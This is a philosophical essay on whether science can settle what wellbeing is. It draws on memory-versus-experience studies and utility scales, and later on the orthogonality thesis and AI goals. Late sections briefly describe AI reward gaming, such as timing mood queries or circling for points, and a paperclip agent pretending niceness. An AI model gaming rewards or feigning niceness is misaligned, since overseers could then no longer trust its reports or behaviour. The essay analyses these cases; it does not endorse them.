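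A similar gap appears in Lorraine Besser-Jones's account, on which wellbeing partly consists in satisfying three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (connection with other people). She draws on research by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. But as Brown and Potter point out, much of that research treats satisfied needs as a route to wellbeing. One study found that people's daily wellbeing varied with how far they had met each need. Researchers can only find this by measuring wellbeing separately from the needs, so their result is good evidence that meeting the needs improves whatever they measured, but poor evidence that wellbeing consists in meeting them.

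Prinzing accepts that data alone can't establish what wellbeing is. Chemists found out what water is by collecting samples and looking for what they had in common, which was H2O. Suppose psychologists did the same with people whom everyone regards as living well, and found that they all had very high life satisfaction. We could still sensibly ask how good life satisfaction is, and whether there is more to living well. Prinzing thinks this is because wellbeing, unlike water, is a normative kind, meaning that it must be good for the person who has it, whatever else is true of it.

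Prinzing proposes that researchers treat concepts of wellbeing as tools. They argue about what is good for people, define a concept that suits their purpose, use it in research, and revise it in response to what they find. A good concept should help to evaluate how someone is doing, be precise and measurable, and pick out something that people can change. Researchers concerned with teachers might begin by combining mood with a sense of purpose, discover that teachers' reports of purpose mostly repeat their mood that day, and then look for a better way to capture purpose. But they might also drop purpose because it is hard to measure, which would change their concept for a reason unrelated to what is good for teachers. His requirement that a concept help to evaluate lives should rule out the worst changes of this kind, but applying it requires a view about what is good for people.

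Brown and Potter doubt that new concepts are needed. They suggest that researchers could model particular aspects of wellbeing as people ordinarily understand it. They admit that this might differ little in practice from Prinzing's proposal.

In *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, Fumagalli (2022) separates the work of philosophers and scientists more sharply. Fumagalli argues that philosophers should supply general theories of wellbeing and scientists should build measures based on them. Under the proposed reform, philosophers must offer theories that scientists can use, and scientists may sometimes use several at once. Fumagalli adds that researchers needn't wait for philosophers to agree, because the leading theories already support many of the same policies, such as improving people's health.

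Fumagalli thinks that how easily we can measure something is relevant to choosing a measure but not to what wellbeing consists in. One of his examples is Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger's U-index, the proportion of time that people spend in an unpleasant state. If the teacher is awake for 16 hours and feels bad for four of them, her score is 25 per cent. The index is convenient, partly because people don't have to rate how intense their bad feelings were. But an hour of mild annoyance counts as much as an hour of despair, and an hour of contentment as much as an hour of joy, so even a hedonist would object to treating the index as the whole of wellbeing.

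Each of these proposals relies on a normative assumption that doesn't come from the data. Bishop must assume that psychologists study wellbeing itself and not a cause or sign of it. In Prinzing's proposal, researchers need views about what makes a life good, and in Fumagalli's, scientists need a philosophical theory before they can say what they are measuring. This is a serious criticism of Bishop, who hopes to break down the division between descriptive science and normative philosophy, but it is hardly a criticism of Prinzing and Fumagalli, who say openly that normative theory is needed.

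Evidence often depends on assumptions. An astronomer who uses a photograph to test a theory about a distant star assumes that the telescope works, and the photograph can still support the theory. But she can check the telescope by pointing it at something whose appearance she already knows, such as a lamp across the valley. We can check people's judgements of wellbeing against known answers only in easy cases, such as agony, where every account agrees.

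So whether psychological evidence can favour one account depends largely on what the two sides already accept. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both accept that judgements about equally happy lives are a fair guide to wellbeing unless something distorts them. Rowland's survey then counts against Ruth's hedonism, though a convincing account of a distortion would help her. If she thinks that such judgements are not evidence, and that hedonism follows from what it means for something to matter to a person, the survey gives her no reason to change her mind. The argument from equal predictions is right about findings taken by themselves, but it fails when both sides accept a premise that connects judgements with wellbeing, which no survey can make them accept.

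### When facts about desires help to fix wellbeing

Psychology has a more direct role under an informed-desire account, because what the teacher would want if she knew the facts is a question about her mind. The question is hard to answer because nobody can give her all the facts and see what she then wants.

Psychologists could approximate an answer. They could let her spend a month at a school near her home, introduce her to teachers who moved and teachers who stayed, correct her mistakes about the pay, and then ask her again. If she had wanted to stay only because she imagined the new pupils would be hostile, the month might change her mind. An informed-desire theorist would count that change as evidence about what is good for her, not only about how to get it.

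In a sense, this result settles a question about wellbeing, but only for someone who has already accepted the account. A hedonist will ask whether the teacher was happier during the month, and an objective-list theorist will want to know what happened to her friendships.

The result also does not show whether the teacher's informed desires matter more than her present ones. Fumagalli notes that actual preferences are usually easier to identify, but that many philosophers find informed preferences a much more plausible guide to wellbeing, because actual ones often rest on false beliefs. He adds that the more plausible theory may be the right one to use even when it is harder to apply. If the teacher had refused the trial month and still wanted to stay, a researcher could record that wish in a minute, but it would remain a philosophical question whether the wish determined what was good for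 her.

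## Questions that are partly factual and partly conceptual

Suppose the teacher agrees to the trial month at the school near her home and uses her phone to rate how she feels several times a day. For three weeks her ratings are poor. She gets lost in the building and eats lunch alone. The last week goes well, and when the system asks her afterwards how the month was, she says it was lovely and she would gladly do it again. To judge whether the month was good for her, the system needs facts about how memory works. The answer also depends on whether wellbeing is a matter of how she felt at the time or how she judges the month afterwards. Questions like this are a way to test whether the two obstacles are separate.

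### Remembered and momentary feeling

Psychologists have produced the same mismatch with cold water. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most of them still found unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, as did 24 of 37 in a second run.

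During each trial the students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds the average rating was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. Over the rest of the long trial it fell by 2.65, to 5.69. Kahneman and colleagues think that people judge a past episode roughly by averaging its worst moment and its last, and largely ignore how long it lasted. If the worst moment came at 60 seconds, the short trial scores about 8.4 and the long trial about 7.0 (the average of 8.34 and 5.69). So students should remember the long trial as less unpleasant, although it contains all the discomfort of the short trial and half a minute more. Eleven students felt little or no relief as the water warmed. Six of them favoured the short trial and five the long one, as this explanation predicts.

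Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the long trial a mistake. They doubt that a student who was offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water, and no student mentioned an advantage that justified the extra discomfort. If the students wanted to suffer as little as possible, it is a fact that they chose wrongly.

In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested a gentler ending on 682 patients having their bowels examined with a flexible tube. For about half of them, chosen at random, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. These patients rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 in the other group. Afterwards they rated the total discomfort at 4.4, against 4.9.

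This is weaker evidence of a conflict between memory and experience than the cold-water study. The modified procedure lasted only about a minute longer on average, and the average pain was slightly lower, so total pain was about the same in the two groups. Remembered pain also correlated fairly closely with average pain (0.56), though hardly at all with duration (0.10).

One factual question is whether the gentler ending makes patients more likely to return. Repeat examinations can catch cancer early, which is good for people on every account of wellbeing. Over about five years, 53 per cent of patients with the gentler ending returned, against 48 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctor found, the odds of returning were 41 per cent higher,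 but with a plausible range of 2 to 96 per cent.

We can remove these consequences to isolate the conceptual part. Suppose a patient will never need another examination and will seldom think about this one. If her doctor adds three mildly unpleasant minutes, she will later say, if asked, that the examination wasn't too bad. A hedonist will object to adding them unless the better memory spares her more unpleasant feeling than the extra minutes cause. Someone who equates wellbeing with a person's own judgement of her life may count her more favourable judgement as a reason to add them. A desire theorist has to choose between her wish at the time to get it over with and her later preference for the longer examination.

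Kahneman and colleagues expected that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for the sake of a better memory, but that patients who had tried both versions of the procedure would generally choose the longer one. They concluded that there may be no straightforward answer to which preference should have authority. A perfect theory of memory would predict both preferences but would not answer that question.

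### Comparing one person's pleasure with another's

Suppose a head teacher can give a quiet classroom to either the chemistry teacher or the French teacher, and wants to choose whoever would enjoy it more. Suppose also that neuroscientists have found that pleasure depends on how fast a certain kind of brain cell fires. The quiet room would raise the chemistry teacher's rate from 20 to 30 firings a second and the French teacher's from 40 to 55.

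The scans could show that both women would enjoy the room. Researchers could also rank each woman's own states by how pleasant they are, by comparing the scans with what she tells them. But which woman gains more depends on whether the number of extra firings matters (15 for the colleague against 10 for the chemistry teacher) or the proportional increase (37.5 per cent against 50). We would need a theory of how feelings depend on brains to know which matters, and whether the answer is the same for two brains of different sizes.

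*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* describes a similar problem within a single life. We can often say that one outcome is better for someone than another, but it is much less clear what makes one improvement twice as large as another. Greaves compares this with asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. A cube with twice the width has four times the face area and eight times the volume. Ordinary talk about size doesn't determine which of these three measures should double, so the question has no answer until somebody specifies one.

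One way to fix a scale for wellbeing uses risk. Let A be the best outcome for the teacher, with a utility of 1, and C the worst, with a utility of 0. Suppose that getting a middling outcome B for certain is exactly as good for her as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C. Then

u(B) = 0.7 × u(A) + 0.3 × u(C) = 0.7

and the step from C to B is more than twice as large as the step from B to A. The method determines how the steps compare, but not the zero point or the size of the unit. Doubling all her numbers would describe her equally well.

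The economist John Harsanyi proved that, on certain assumptions, the overall goodness of an outcome is a sum of such utilities. He took this as a defence of utilitarianism, which says that overall goodness is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had not shown that these utilities measure wellbeing. Greaves replies that, at least before decision theory, the word "wellbeing" probably didn't refer to one exact scale. If so, Harsanyi was making a vague word precise, and there was no exact quantity that he had failed to measure. She holds this view tentatively, because it depends on how words get their meanings.

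If happiness turned out to depend on a firing rate or a hormone level, that would provide another possible scale for measuring it. Greaves sees no particular reason to expect a physical scale to reflect how much a change matters to the person. Ten more firings a second might be a great relief to someone in despair but barely noticeable to someone who is content. Whether to adopt such a scale would therefore depend partly on a judgement about which changes matter more.

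Some disputes about the scale are only about words. Two people might agree that we should take the square root of a number w for each person and add up the results. One says that w is wellbeing and that the square root gives extra weight to people who are badly off. The other says that the square root of w is itself wellbeing. They will rank every outcome in the same order, so they seem to disagree only about what to call "wellbeing".

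Suppose a head teacher must give a classroom to either a chemistry teacher, who would gain 0.3 on her own utility scale, or a colleague, who would gain 0.2 on hers. The chemistry teacher should get the room if a unit is worth the same on both scales, but the colleague should get it if her unit is worth twice as much. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's method doesn't provide a way to convert one person's units into another's, and sets that issue aside. The head teacher could adopt a convention, such as treating the distance from worst to best as equal for everyone. But the colleague could object that her pleasures are more intense than other people's and that the convention gives them too little weight.

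It isn't clear whether this complaint is about a fact. There may be a truth about how her pleasure compares with the chemistry teacher's, which a good enough theory of the brain would reveal. Or there may be no such truth beyond rough comparisons, such as that a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. We can't use the fixed-facts test to tell which is true, because people have to know what the psychological facts are before they can imagine agreeing on all of them.

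### Whether long commutes lower wellbeing

Scientists often make claims that are partly factual and partly conceptual. Alexandrova (2016), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, calls these "mixed claims". A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a value judgement. One of her examples is the finding that people with long commutes tend to have lower wellbeing.

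If we take this as a claim about causes, we can split it in two:

- Long commutes lower X.
- X is what wellbeing consists in.

Whether long commutes lower wellbeing is partly a factual question, which research can test once someone has said what wellbeing is. Testing it is hard, because people who accept long commutes may have been gloomy to begin with, and researchers would want evidence about moods, stress hormones and behaviour. The conceptual question is what counts as wellbeing. Suppose a survey finds that teachers who drive an hour to work feel worse during the day than those who drive ten minutes, but are just as satisfied with their lives, perhaps because they have bigger houses. The longer commute then lowers wellbeing if wellbeing is momentary feeling, but not if it is life satisfaction.

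The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted to keep value judgements like the second part out of science. Following his approach, a psychologist would report only "if wellbeing is life satisfaction, then long commutes don't lower it" and leave others to decide whether wellbeing is life satisfaction. Alexandrova objects that the psychologist must still choose which conditionals to investigate. She can't simply use the public's idea of wellbeing, because the public disagrees. She can't cover every view either, since some traditions identify wellbeing with knowledge of God or a meditative state, and leaving these out requires judging how plausible they are.

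Nagel's supporters could suggest that philosophers make these choices and scientists do the rest. Alexandrova answers that value judgements recur throughout the research, as when a psychologist has to decide what counts as healthy parental involvement. She adds that scientists learn about values from their work. For example, developmental psychologists came to regard attachment to a carer as crucial to a child's wellbeing because they had seen what happens to orphans in institutions.

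These are good reasons for scientists to help choose the standard, but they don't show that the two parts of the commuting claim are the same. A psychologist may change her mind about what is good for children because of what she saw in an orphanage, but someone with a different account of wellbeing can accept her observations and draw another conclusion. The conditionals are also still useful for checking how much depends on the choice of standard.

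Alexandrova is right that hiding the standard of wellbeing being used does harm. She warns of researchers who impose a view of wellbeing that the people they study have good reason to reject, and of others who don't notice that they have adopted one. For example, a British Treasury economist once told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis is simply what evaluation means. The standard also limits what researchers can find. Those who rely on life-satisfaction questionnaires can't discover that a man who constantly complains is living well, and those who measure only pleasure can't discover that a tortured artist is doing well.

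Hersch argues in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that policymakers must choose a standard of wellbeing if they want useful guidance. One proposal he examines is Daniel Hausman's, which treats people's choices as evidence of what is good for them when they know their options, judge their own good well and aim at it. Hausman relies on platitudes about wellbeing to tell when these conditions hold. Hersch replies that other platitudes support other measures, such as questionnaires, and that platitudes give no guidance when the measures conflict. He cites a colonoscopy study by Redelmeier and Kahneman as an example of such a conflict.

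Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius propose that governments defer to what people value for their own lives. But Hersch argues that we can only be confident that people are mostly right about this if we have some standard of what is right. Governments could still defer to people's views about wellbeing out of respect, whether or not those views are right, but this might not improve people's wellbeing.

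Hersch offers a compromise for policy in which wellbeing consists of real experiences that the person endorses. It combines the requirements of experience from hedonism, endorsement from desire accounts, and a basis in reality from objective lists. He compares this to three friends choosing a sport to watch. One likes ball games, one dislikes physical contact and one prefers team sports, so they settle on volleyball. Under this compromise, neither the teacher's comfortable illusion nor the recovery of a stranger she never hears about again counts toward her wellbeing.

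Hersch claims only that the compromise is useful, not that it is true. It contradicts each family of theories on some point. For example, a hedonist thinks the deceived husband's pleasure in his marriage is good for him, but the compromise doesn't count it. It also doesn't specify when the endorsement has to happen, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to add three minutes that a patient would refuse at the time but approve of later.

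### The comparison with temperature

The history of temperature gives some reason to hope that measurement will clarify wellbeing. People could tell which of two things was hotter long before they had thermometers. In a passage that Greaves quotes, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern note that numbers for temperature at first only ranked things from colder to hotter, and that thermometry later made the size of the differences meaningful. They thought utility was in a similar position. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang has described how the instruments and the concept of temperature improved together.

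The comparison with thermometry partly holds. Early investigators trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what people felt, and then used the readings to correct those feelings. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermometer gives one reading. Researchers have similarly used momentary ratings of pain to correct people's memories of it, which depend little on how long the pain lasted. Prinzing's cycle, in which researchers revise a concept of wellbeing in light of their findings, follows the same pattern.

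The comparison with thermometers fails where accounts of wellbeing rank lives differently. Readings from rival thermometers might differ on whether one body was twice as far above freezing as another, but they seldom differed on which was hotter. Greaves assumes, for the sake of argument, that all the candidate meanings of "wellbeing" give the same answer about which of two lives is better for a person. Her case for treating the remaining differences as a matter of words relies on that assumption, so it doesn't extend to the dispute between hedonists and desire theorists, who may disagree about whether the teacher is better off in a comfortable illusion or in the life she wants.

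Psychologists also lack a method that physicists had for choosing between scales. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can differ slightly in between, and physicists could ask which readings gave simpler laws of heat. A psychologist might likewise find that momentary mood fits into simple laws about sleep, income and health. That would make mood a useful quantity for science, but it wouldn't show that mood is the only thing that is good for people. Physicists didn't face this further question, because a temperature scale doesn't have to measure what is good for anyone.

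### When new knowledge unsettles a goal

An agent may start with a goal that seems clear, then learn that the goal's terms no longer match what it knows about the world. The physicist Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a machine told to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and churchgoing. Then it comes to understand humans completely in scientific terms and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark suggests that any goal we set could fail in the same way, because we can only state it in terms of what we now believe.

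He includes "happy" in a list of words that exist because evolution gave us preferences, and sees no guarantee that a superintelligent machine would find that these words can be defined rigorously. Only goals stated in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, are sure to stay well defined as the machine learns more. But he knows of no reason to think that we would benefit from a machine pursuing such a goal, or even survive it.

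The example of the souls shows less than this. If there are no souls, the number that reach heaven is zero whatever the machine does. The goal is still defined, but it gives the machine no reason to prefer one action to another. A goal of maximising happiness would be empty in the same way only if science discovered that nobody ever feels good or bad, which is hard to imagine. The evolutionary origin of a word isn't a reason to expect trouble either. Our sense of hot and cold also evolved, and it led people to the concept of temperature, which physics defines precisely.

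A goal is more likely to be unsettled because one word turns out to cover two things. Greaves describes Hartry Field's example of "mass". Isaac Newton's followers held that an object's mass doesn't depend on its speed, and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. According to special relativity, no single quantity has both features. Rest mass stays the same at every speed, while relativistic mass grows with speed. Field argued that nothing in the older use of the word determined which of them it meant.

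Suppose a shipping company tells a machine never to let a cargo's mass exceed 1,000 kilograms. "Mass" can mean rest mass or relativistic mass, which increases with speed, but for lorries and ships the difference is far too small to matter. If the machine ever sends a cargo with a rest mass of 900 kilograms through space at 60 per cent of the speed of light, the cargo's relativistic mass is 1,125 kilograms (900 × 1.25). The machine is then following the instruction if "mass" means rest mass and breaking it if "mass" means relativistic mass, even though the physics is fully known.

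"Make her happy" could split in this way, for instance into how the teacher feels and how she remembers feeling. A better world model would then show the school board a choice it didn't know it had to make, without destroying the goal. Tegmark is right that such choices become more common in unfamiliar situations, since most possible arrangements of matter are unlike anything people have experienced, and our ordinary use of "happy" gives little guidance about them. But his demand that a goal assign a value to every arrangement of particles in the universe is too strong, because an agent only needs to compare the outcomes it could bring about.

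### Separate parts of one question

Factual and conceptual obstacles are distinct even though these cases involve both. Similarly, a rectangle's area depends on its width and its height, but we can change one without changing the other.

We can vary the standard and the facts separately for the teacher's month at the new school. If we keep all her ratings and memories the same but judge the month by her later verdict instead of how she felt at the time, it changes from bad to good. If we judge it by how she felt at the time but suppose she had made friends in the first week, it may also become good. The answer therefore depends on both the facts and the standard. The same checks work for the claim about commuting. They work less well for the quiet classroom, because it is unclear whether the facts include how one woman's pleasure compares with another's. This is a gap in the distinction between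 facts and standards, but the distinction can still be useful in other cases.

The cases do show that the result of the fixed-facts test can change as knowledge grows. Anyone who lists all the facts has to use the concepts available at the time, so a physicist in 1850 could not have listed rest mass and relativistic mass separately. Before psychologists compared momentary ratings with memories, a school board could reasonably have thought that asking the teacher about her month and adding up her feelings were two ways of measuring the same thing. Psychologists answered a factual question about memory, and their answer raised a conceptual question that the board had previously had no reason to ask.

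## What each obstacle shows about an agent's competence

The claim that a machine would be worse at making the teacher happy than at making paperclips could mean that happiness is the harder task, that the machine would do the task worse than somebody else would, or that nobody has told the machine what the task is. The basic orthogonality thesis doesn't distinguish between these meanings, because it is only the claim that intelligent agents with strange goals are possible. A stronger version includes a claim about difficulty.

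### Would you know how to do it for money?

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. According to the weak form, making paperclips is a manageable task, so some possible agent does it for its own sake. According to the strong form, that agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature, and an agent's only difficulty is finding actions that achieve its goal.

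Yudkowsky asks you to imagine that aliens credibly offer you a million dollars for every paperclip you make. You would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a plan would produce, looking for a plan that produced more, or remembering to eat. According to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, an agent that simply wants paperclips could achieve at least as much as you could for the money. This would be false if wanting paperclips for their own sake required the agent to overlook how pointless they are, and overlooking this also made it a worse planner than you.

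Some goals fail the test because of their content. Nobody could earn the money by making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, since that is a contradiction. Other goals are consistent but hopeless, such as Yudkowsky's example of making a scrambled digital summary of the state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible. No agent would succeed at either kind of goal, however much it wanted to, and the strong form doesn't imply that one would.

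Yudkowsky would count it as evidence against the thesis if agents with odd goals had trouble keeping them or building successors that shared them. He claims only that for any goal, some possible agent could pursue it, not that every agent design could. For example, a theoretical design called AIXI-tl can only care about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make it care whether the teacher's husband loves her.

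The article says its thesis covers "nice" machines only to the extent that "nice" has a sense in which, if you were offered a billion dollars to be nice to someone, you could say how and name something physically achievable to do. Much the same condition applies to wellbeing.

Suppose the aliens offer you a million dollars for every point, on an agreed scale, by which you raise the teacher's balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling. You would hire psychologists, sample her moods and study people who had changed jobs. The work might take decades and you would make mistakes, but you would know what kind of work to do.

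Now suppose the aliens offer the money for every point by which you raise her wellbeing. Before you hired anyone, you would ask what they were paying for. Unlike the request about apples, this one isn't contradictory. Each account of wellbeing describes something you could try to bring about, but the aliens haven't said which one they will reward.

### A fixed account, an undefined word and a deferential goal

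The aliens might reply that they meant pleasant feeling, or they might never reply. They might also say that they will pay for whatever wellbeing really is, and that finding out is your job. An agent could have any of these kinds of goal, and each requires something different of it.

When an agent's goal specifies what counts as wellbeing, such as a balance of pleasant feeling, the agent needs to know psychology and any other facts relevant to that account. It doesn't need an opinion about whether hedonism is true. The people who chose hedonism may have chosen badly, but that wouldn't make the agent any less skilled at what they asked for.

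If the goal is "raise her wellbeing" and "wellbeing" is undefined, nothing determines how to read the goal, so the agent needs someone to specify it. An exchange about a machine that plays the board game Go shows why intelligence can't replace that specification. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win. They asked why it should realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but never realise that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that whether killing everyone has negative utility depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false when killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged. If it means a lower balance of pleasure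 over suffering in the world, the claim may well be true. A clever machine could assess either claim, but being clever wouldn't be enough for it to know which one a person meant by the phrase.

A working program can't leave such a gap. A guess or an accident of design will determine how it scores outcomes, and it will then pursue a fixed account of wellbeing that nobody deliberately chose.

An agent with a deferential goal, such as "promote whatever wellbeing turns out to be", needs philosophical skill as well as knowledge of psychology. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argues that a good future depends on answering hard philosophical questions correctly, so it matters whether machines could have this skill. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives several reasons for optimism. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so machines could do it quickly. They could also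 devise schemes for producing better philosophers. And developers can presumably reproduce in a machine whatever enables people to know things about philosophy.

That last reason is weaker for wellbeing than for other subjects, because people may not know which account of wellbeing is correct. A machine that reproduced our abilities might arrive at the same disagreement more quickly. Forethought accepts that an upgraded version of today's models wouldn't automatically answer every philosophical question.

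Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, divides the problem into capability and disposition. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to reason that way. One difficulty is that it is hard to check whether a machine is reasoning well about ethics, because ethical conclusions can't be tested against events as forecasts can.

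Carlsmith also thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend some of our concepts to unfamiliar cases. If wellbeing is one of those concepts, an agent told to promote whatever wellbeing turns out to be would be looking for an answer that doesn't exist. So the people who set the goal should say what the agent ought to do in that case. They might tell it to ask the teacher, or to avoid any change that makes her worse off on one of the main accounts of wellbeing.

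### What it is worth to find out

To compare what the two obstacles cost an agent, we can use a simpler formula than Zhu's, one that covers a single choice. Let P(o | a) be the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and let U(o) be a score for how good that outcome is. The expected score of an action is

P(o_1 | a) × U(o_1) + P(o_2 | a) × U(o_2) + … + P(o_n | a) × U(o_n)

As before, the factual obstacle affects P and the conceptual obstacle affects U. Müller and Cannon point out that AI researchers usually give a system its U and expect it to stay the same however capable the system becomes. They quote the philosopher Olav Vassend as saying that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from revising U instead of P, though hardly anyone has considered this possibility.

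We can also use the formula to calculate what an agent would gain by removing each kind of ignorance. The teacher could lead one of three lives: the comfortable illusion (A), the life she wants (B), or the life of discovery and friends (C). Suppose the system has a hedonist U, which scores A at 80 and B at 50.

Option X is to offer her an easy job and reassuring evidence about her marriage. If she is a trusting person, she will accept both and lead life A. If she is suspicious, she will see through the evidence, turn down the job and settle into life B. The system thinks these equally likely, so X has an expected score of

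0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65

Option Y is to find her a lighter timetable and leave her beliefs alone. This option will certainly score 60. The system should therefore choose X.

Now suppose it can first find out whether she is trusting. If she is, it chooses X and gets 80. If she isn't, it chooses Y and gets 60. Before it knows the result, its expected score is

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70

So knowing the psychological fact raises the expected score by 5 points, because half the time it prevents the system from choosing an option that is 10 points worse. A system that scored lives by desire satisfaction could use the same finding about her, but by its measure X would go better if she were suspicious, since the desire scores are 40 for A and 85 for B.

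For the conceptual obstacle, suppose the system knows everything about all three lives and can choose any of them. Its goal is deferential, and it gives a credence (a degree of confidence) of one third to each account of wellbeing. Averaging each life's scores gives:

- A: (80 + 40 + 30) ÷ 3 = 50
- B: (50 + 85 + 45) ÷ 3 = 60
- C: (45 + 50 + 90) ÷ 3 = 61.7

It should choose C. If it could first learn which account was correct, it would choose A under hedonism, B under the desire account and C under the objective list. Its expected score would rise by 23.3 points to (80 + 85 + 90) ÷ 3 = 85.

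But no ordinary psychological observation would provide any of that gain. Suppose the system scans the teacher's brain and gets a result that was equally likely on all three accounts. By the argument from equal predictions, its credences stay at one third each. C is still the best choice at 61.7, so the scan has added nothing. (A survey of people's judgements about wellbeing might shift the credences, if the system already accepts that such judgements are evidence.)

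A philosophical argument could help without settling everything. Suppose one would establish only whether the objective-list account is correct. If it is, the system chooses C and gets 90. If it isn't, hedonism and the desire account have credences of one half each, and B is best with an average of 67.5. The expected score is then

(1/3) × 90 + (2/3) × 67.5 = 75

which is 13.3 points better than choosing without the argument.

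These figures for the deferential goal assume that the system is certain that one of the three accounts is correct, since its credences add up to one. If none is correct, the 23.3 points are the value of a discovery that nobody can make. The averages also depend on the common scale assumed in the table of lives.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that when people are unsure which moral theory is right, how they should act depends on whether the theories only rank the options, also measure how far apart the options are, or measure this on scales that we can compare across theories. If the accounts only rank the teacher's lives, for example, we can treat the accounts as three voters, and B beats both A and C by two votes to one. B also comes first if we rescale the scores so that all three accounts have the same spread.

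An undefined word can produce the same numbers with a different meaning. Suppose the aliens pay a thousand dollars a point, and you think they are equally likely to have meant any of the three accounts. Your expected payment is about $61,700 if you choose C, and $85,000 if you first ring them to ask which one they meant. Your credences here are about what the aliens meant, so an old email from them would be evidence. You also don't have to assume a common scale, because they pay for every point in dollars. Unlike you, an agent with a deferential goal has nobody it can ring for the answer.

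### From philosophers' disagreement to an agent's ability

If a machine has a fixed account of wellbeing, philosophers' disagreement about what wellbeing is doesn't show that the machine would be less able to promote it than to make paperclips. A machine that aims at pleasant feeling, for example, could be superb at producing it while philosophers still argued about whether pleasant feeling is all that matters.

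If the goal is an undefined word, we can't say the machine performed badly either, because no one has said what it was supposed to do. The argument is stronger for a deferential goal, because centuries of disagreement are some evidence that the question is hard. But you would find it just as hard if the aliens paid you to answer it. The difficulty comes from the goal, which is consistent with the strong form of the thesis. Under that form, some goals can be much harder than others, but wanting the answer for its own sake doesn't make it any harder for an agent to find.

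Another version of the claim compares an agent that pursues happiness with one that pursues something else. The question is then which skills are goal-specific, meaning that an agent needs them for one goal but not for another. Knowledge of psychology is less specific to happiness than it seems. Arbital points out that an agent that only wants paperclips has reason to do scientific research and to pretend to be nice, if either will lead to more paperclips. To pretend convincingly, it would have to know a good deal about what people like. But it would not need to know which account of wellbeing is correct, except perhaps to predict what philosophers will say.

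*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this separation of knowledge from goals. It argues that decision theory unrealistically assumes the two are independent. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

This seems right about how agents learn, and Yudkowsky accepts part of it. An agent has to choose which experiments to run, and that choice depends on its goals. A system that had spent years raising the teacher's mood would know a lot about her moods and little about whether her closest friend would come over at midnight. If the school board replaced the system's U with one that scored friendship, the system would do badly at first. So there can be good reason to expect an agent built for one goal to be poor at another. The reason is that it hasn't learned certain facts, which it could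 learn, and not that philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is.

### From psychological skill to the right target

A system can understand the teacher well without knowing what is good for her, and assuming otherwise is the opposite mistake. It might predict her moods to the hour and her words before she says them. Those predictions would be excellent estimates of P, but they are compatible with any U, including one that nobody would want.

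In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung gives examples from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it. Systems trained to play video games often become very good at collecting rewards without playing as intended, for example by moving in circles indefinitely. A system rewarded according to the number the teacher enters on her phone might similarly learn to ask how she feels only on Friday afternoons.

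Dung also distinguishes being good at moral reasoning from being motivated by it. A superintelligent machine might write the best ethics papers and still want only paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that being very good at planning how to reach goals doesn't guarantee that an agent has any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

Müller and Cannon think that a machine with general intelligence, and not just skill at achieving a given goal, would reflect on its goals and might revise them, as people do. Häggström agrees that such a machine could reflect, but asks what standard it would use. A machine that still wants paperclips would judge a proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it, so it would normally keep the old goal. He allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful machine offers it 10^17 paperclips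 if it will care about ecosystems instead.

On this reasoning, a hedonist machine that wondered whether to pursue desire satisfaction would ask which goal led to more pleasure, and that would not test whether hedonism is correct. Häggström argues that if a machine gave up making paperclips for something better, its goal can't have been just to make paperclips. It must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier", which is partly deferential from the start. The same would apply to a machine that abandoned hedonism after finding a better account. So Müller and Cannon's picture may be a good description of an agent with a deferential goal, which has a reason to look for a better account, but it doesn't follow that every intelligent agent has such a goal.

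A more serious objection appears in the comments on *General purpose intelligence* (Armstrong, 2012), which defends a restricted form of the orthogonality thesis. A commenter suggested that agents may need philosophical ability to improve themselves beyond a certain point, and that this ability might lead them all to adopt the same goal. Perhaps the ultimate philosopher would find every goal arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. If so, we could rely on a sufficiently capable agent to have the right target after all.

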